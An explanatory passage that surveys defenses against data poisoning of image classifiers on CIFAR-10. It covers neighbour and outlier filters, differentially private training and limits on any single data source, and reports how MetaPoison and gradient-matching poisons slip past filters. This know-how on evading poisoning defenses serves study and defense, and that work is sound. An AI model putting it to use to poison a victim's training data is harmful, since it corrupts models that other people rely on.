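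Filtering after fine-tuning is likely to work much less well. In the successful AlexNet attacks, the poisons ended up among images with their own label in feature space, and so did the target, so a neighbour test on those features would not flag the poisons. A victim who trains from scratch has no earlier features to inspect, unless they use a network someone else trained on clean data.

Attacks that model the training process leave less for a feature filter to detect. MetaPoison's poisons lay outside the target's class even before fine-tuning, and Huang and colleagues expect this to weaken neighbour tests, though they did not run one. Geiping and colleagues tested an outlier filter against gradient matching, using networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 poisons. When the filter deleted 500 images, 248 were poisons. If it searched only the 5,000 images of the poisoned class,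 as the totals suggest, deleting 500 at random would have removed about 200 poisons.

Catching some of the poisons may not stop the attack either, because it can work without all of them. Huang and colleagues made 5,000 poisons together and used a random 500 of them, which worked better than a set of 500 made together.

Differentially private training limits how much any one image can change the weights and adds noise to the updates, so it does not need to identify the poisons. In Geiping and colleagues' tests, it reduced gradient matching's success rate to below 15% only when accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by more than 20 percentage points.

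An easier precaution, advised by Huang and colleagues, is to prevent any single source from supplying a large part of the data or of any one class. Schwarzschild and colleagues looked at the first 100 Google Images results for each CIFAR-10 class name and found that the largest source supplied between 5 images, for frogs, and 14, for dogs. An attacker with one website would control a modest share of a class collected this way, but MetaPoison succeeded with 25 poisons among 50,000 images when the attacker knew the victim's starting weights.
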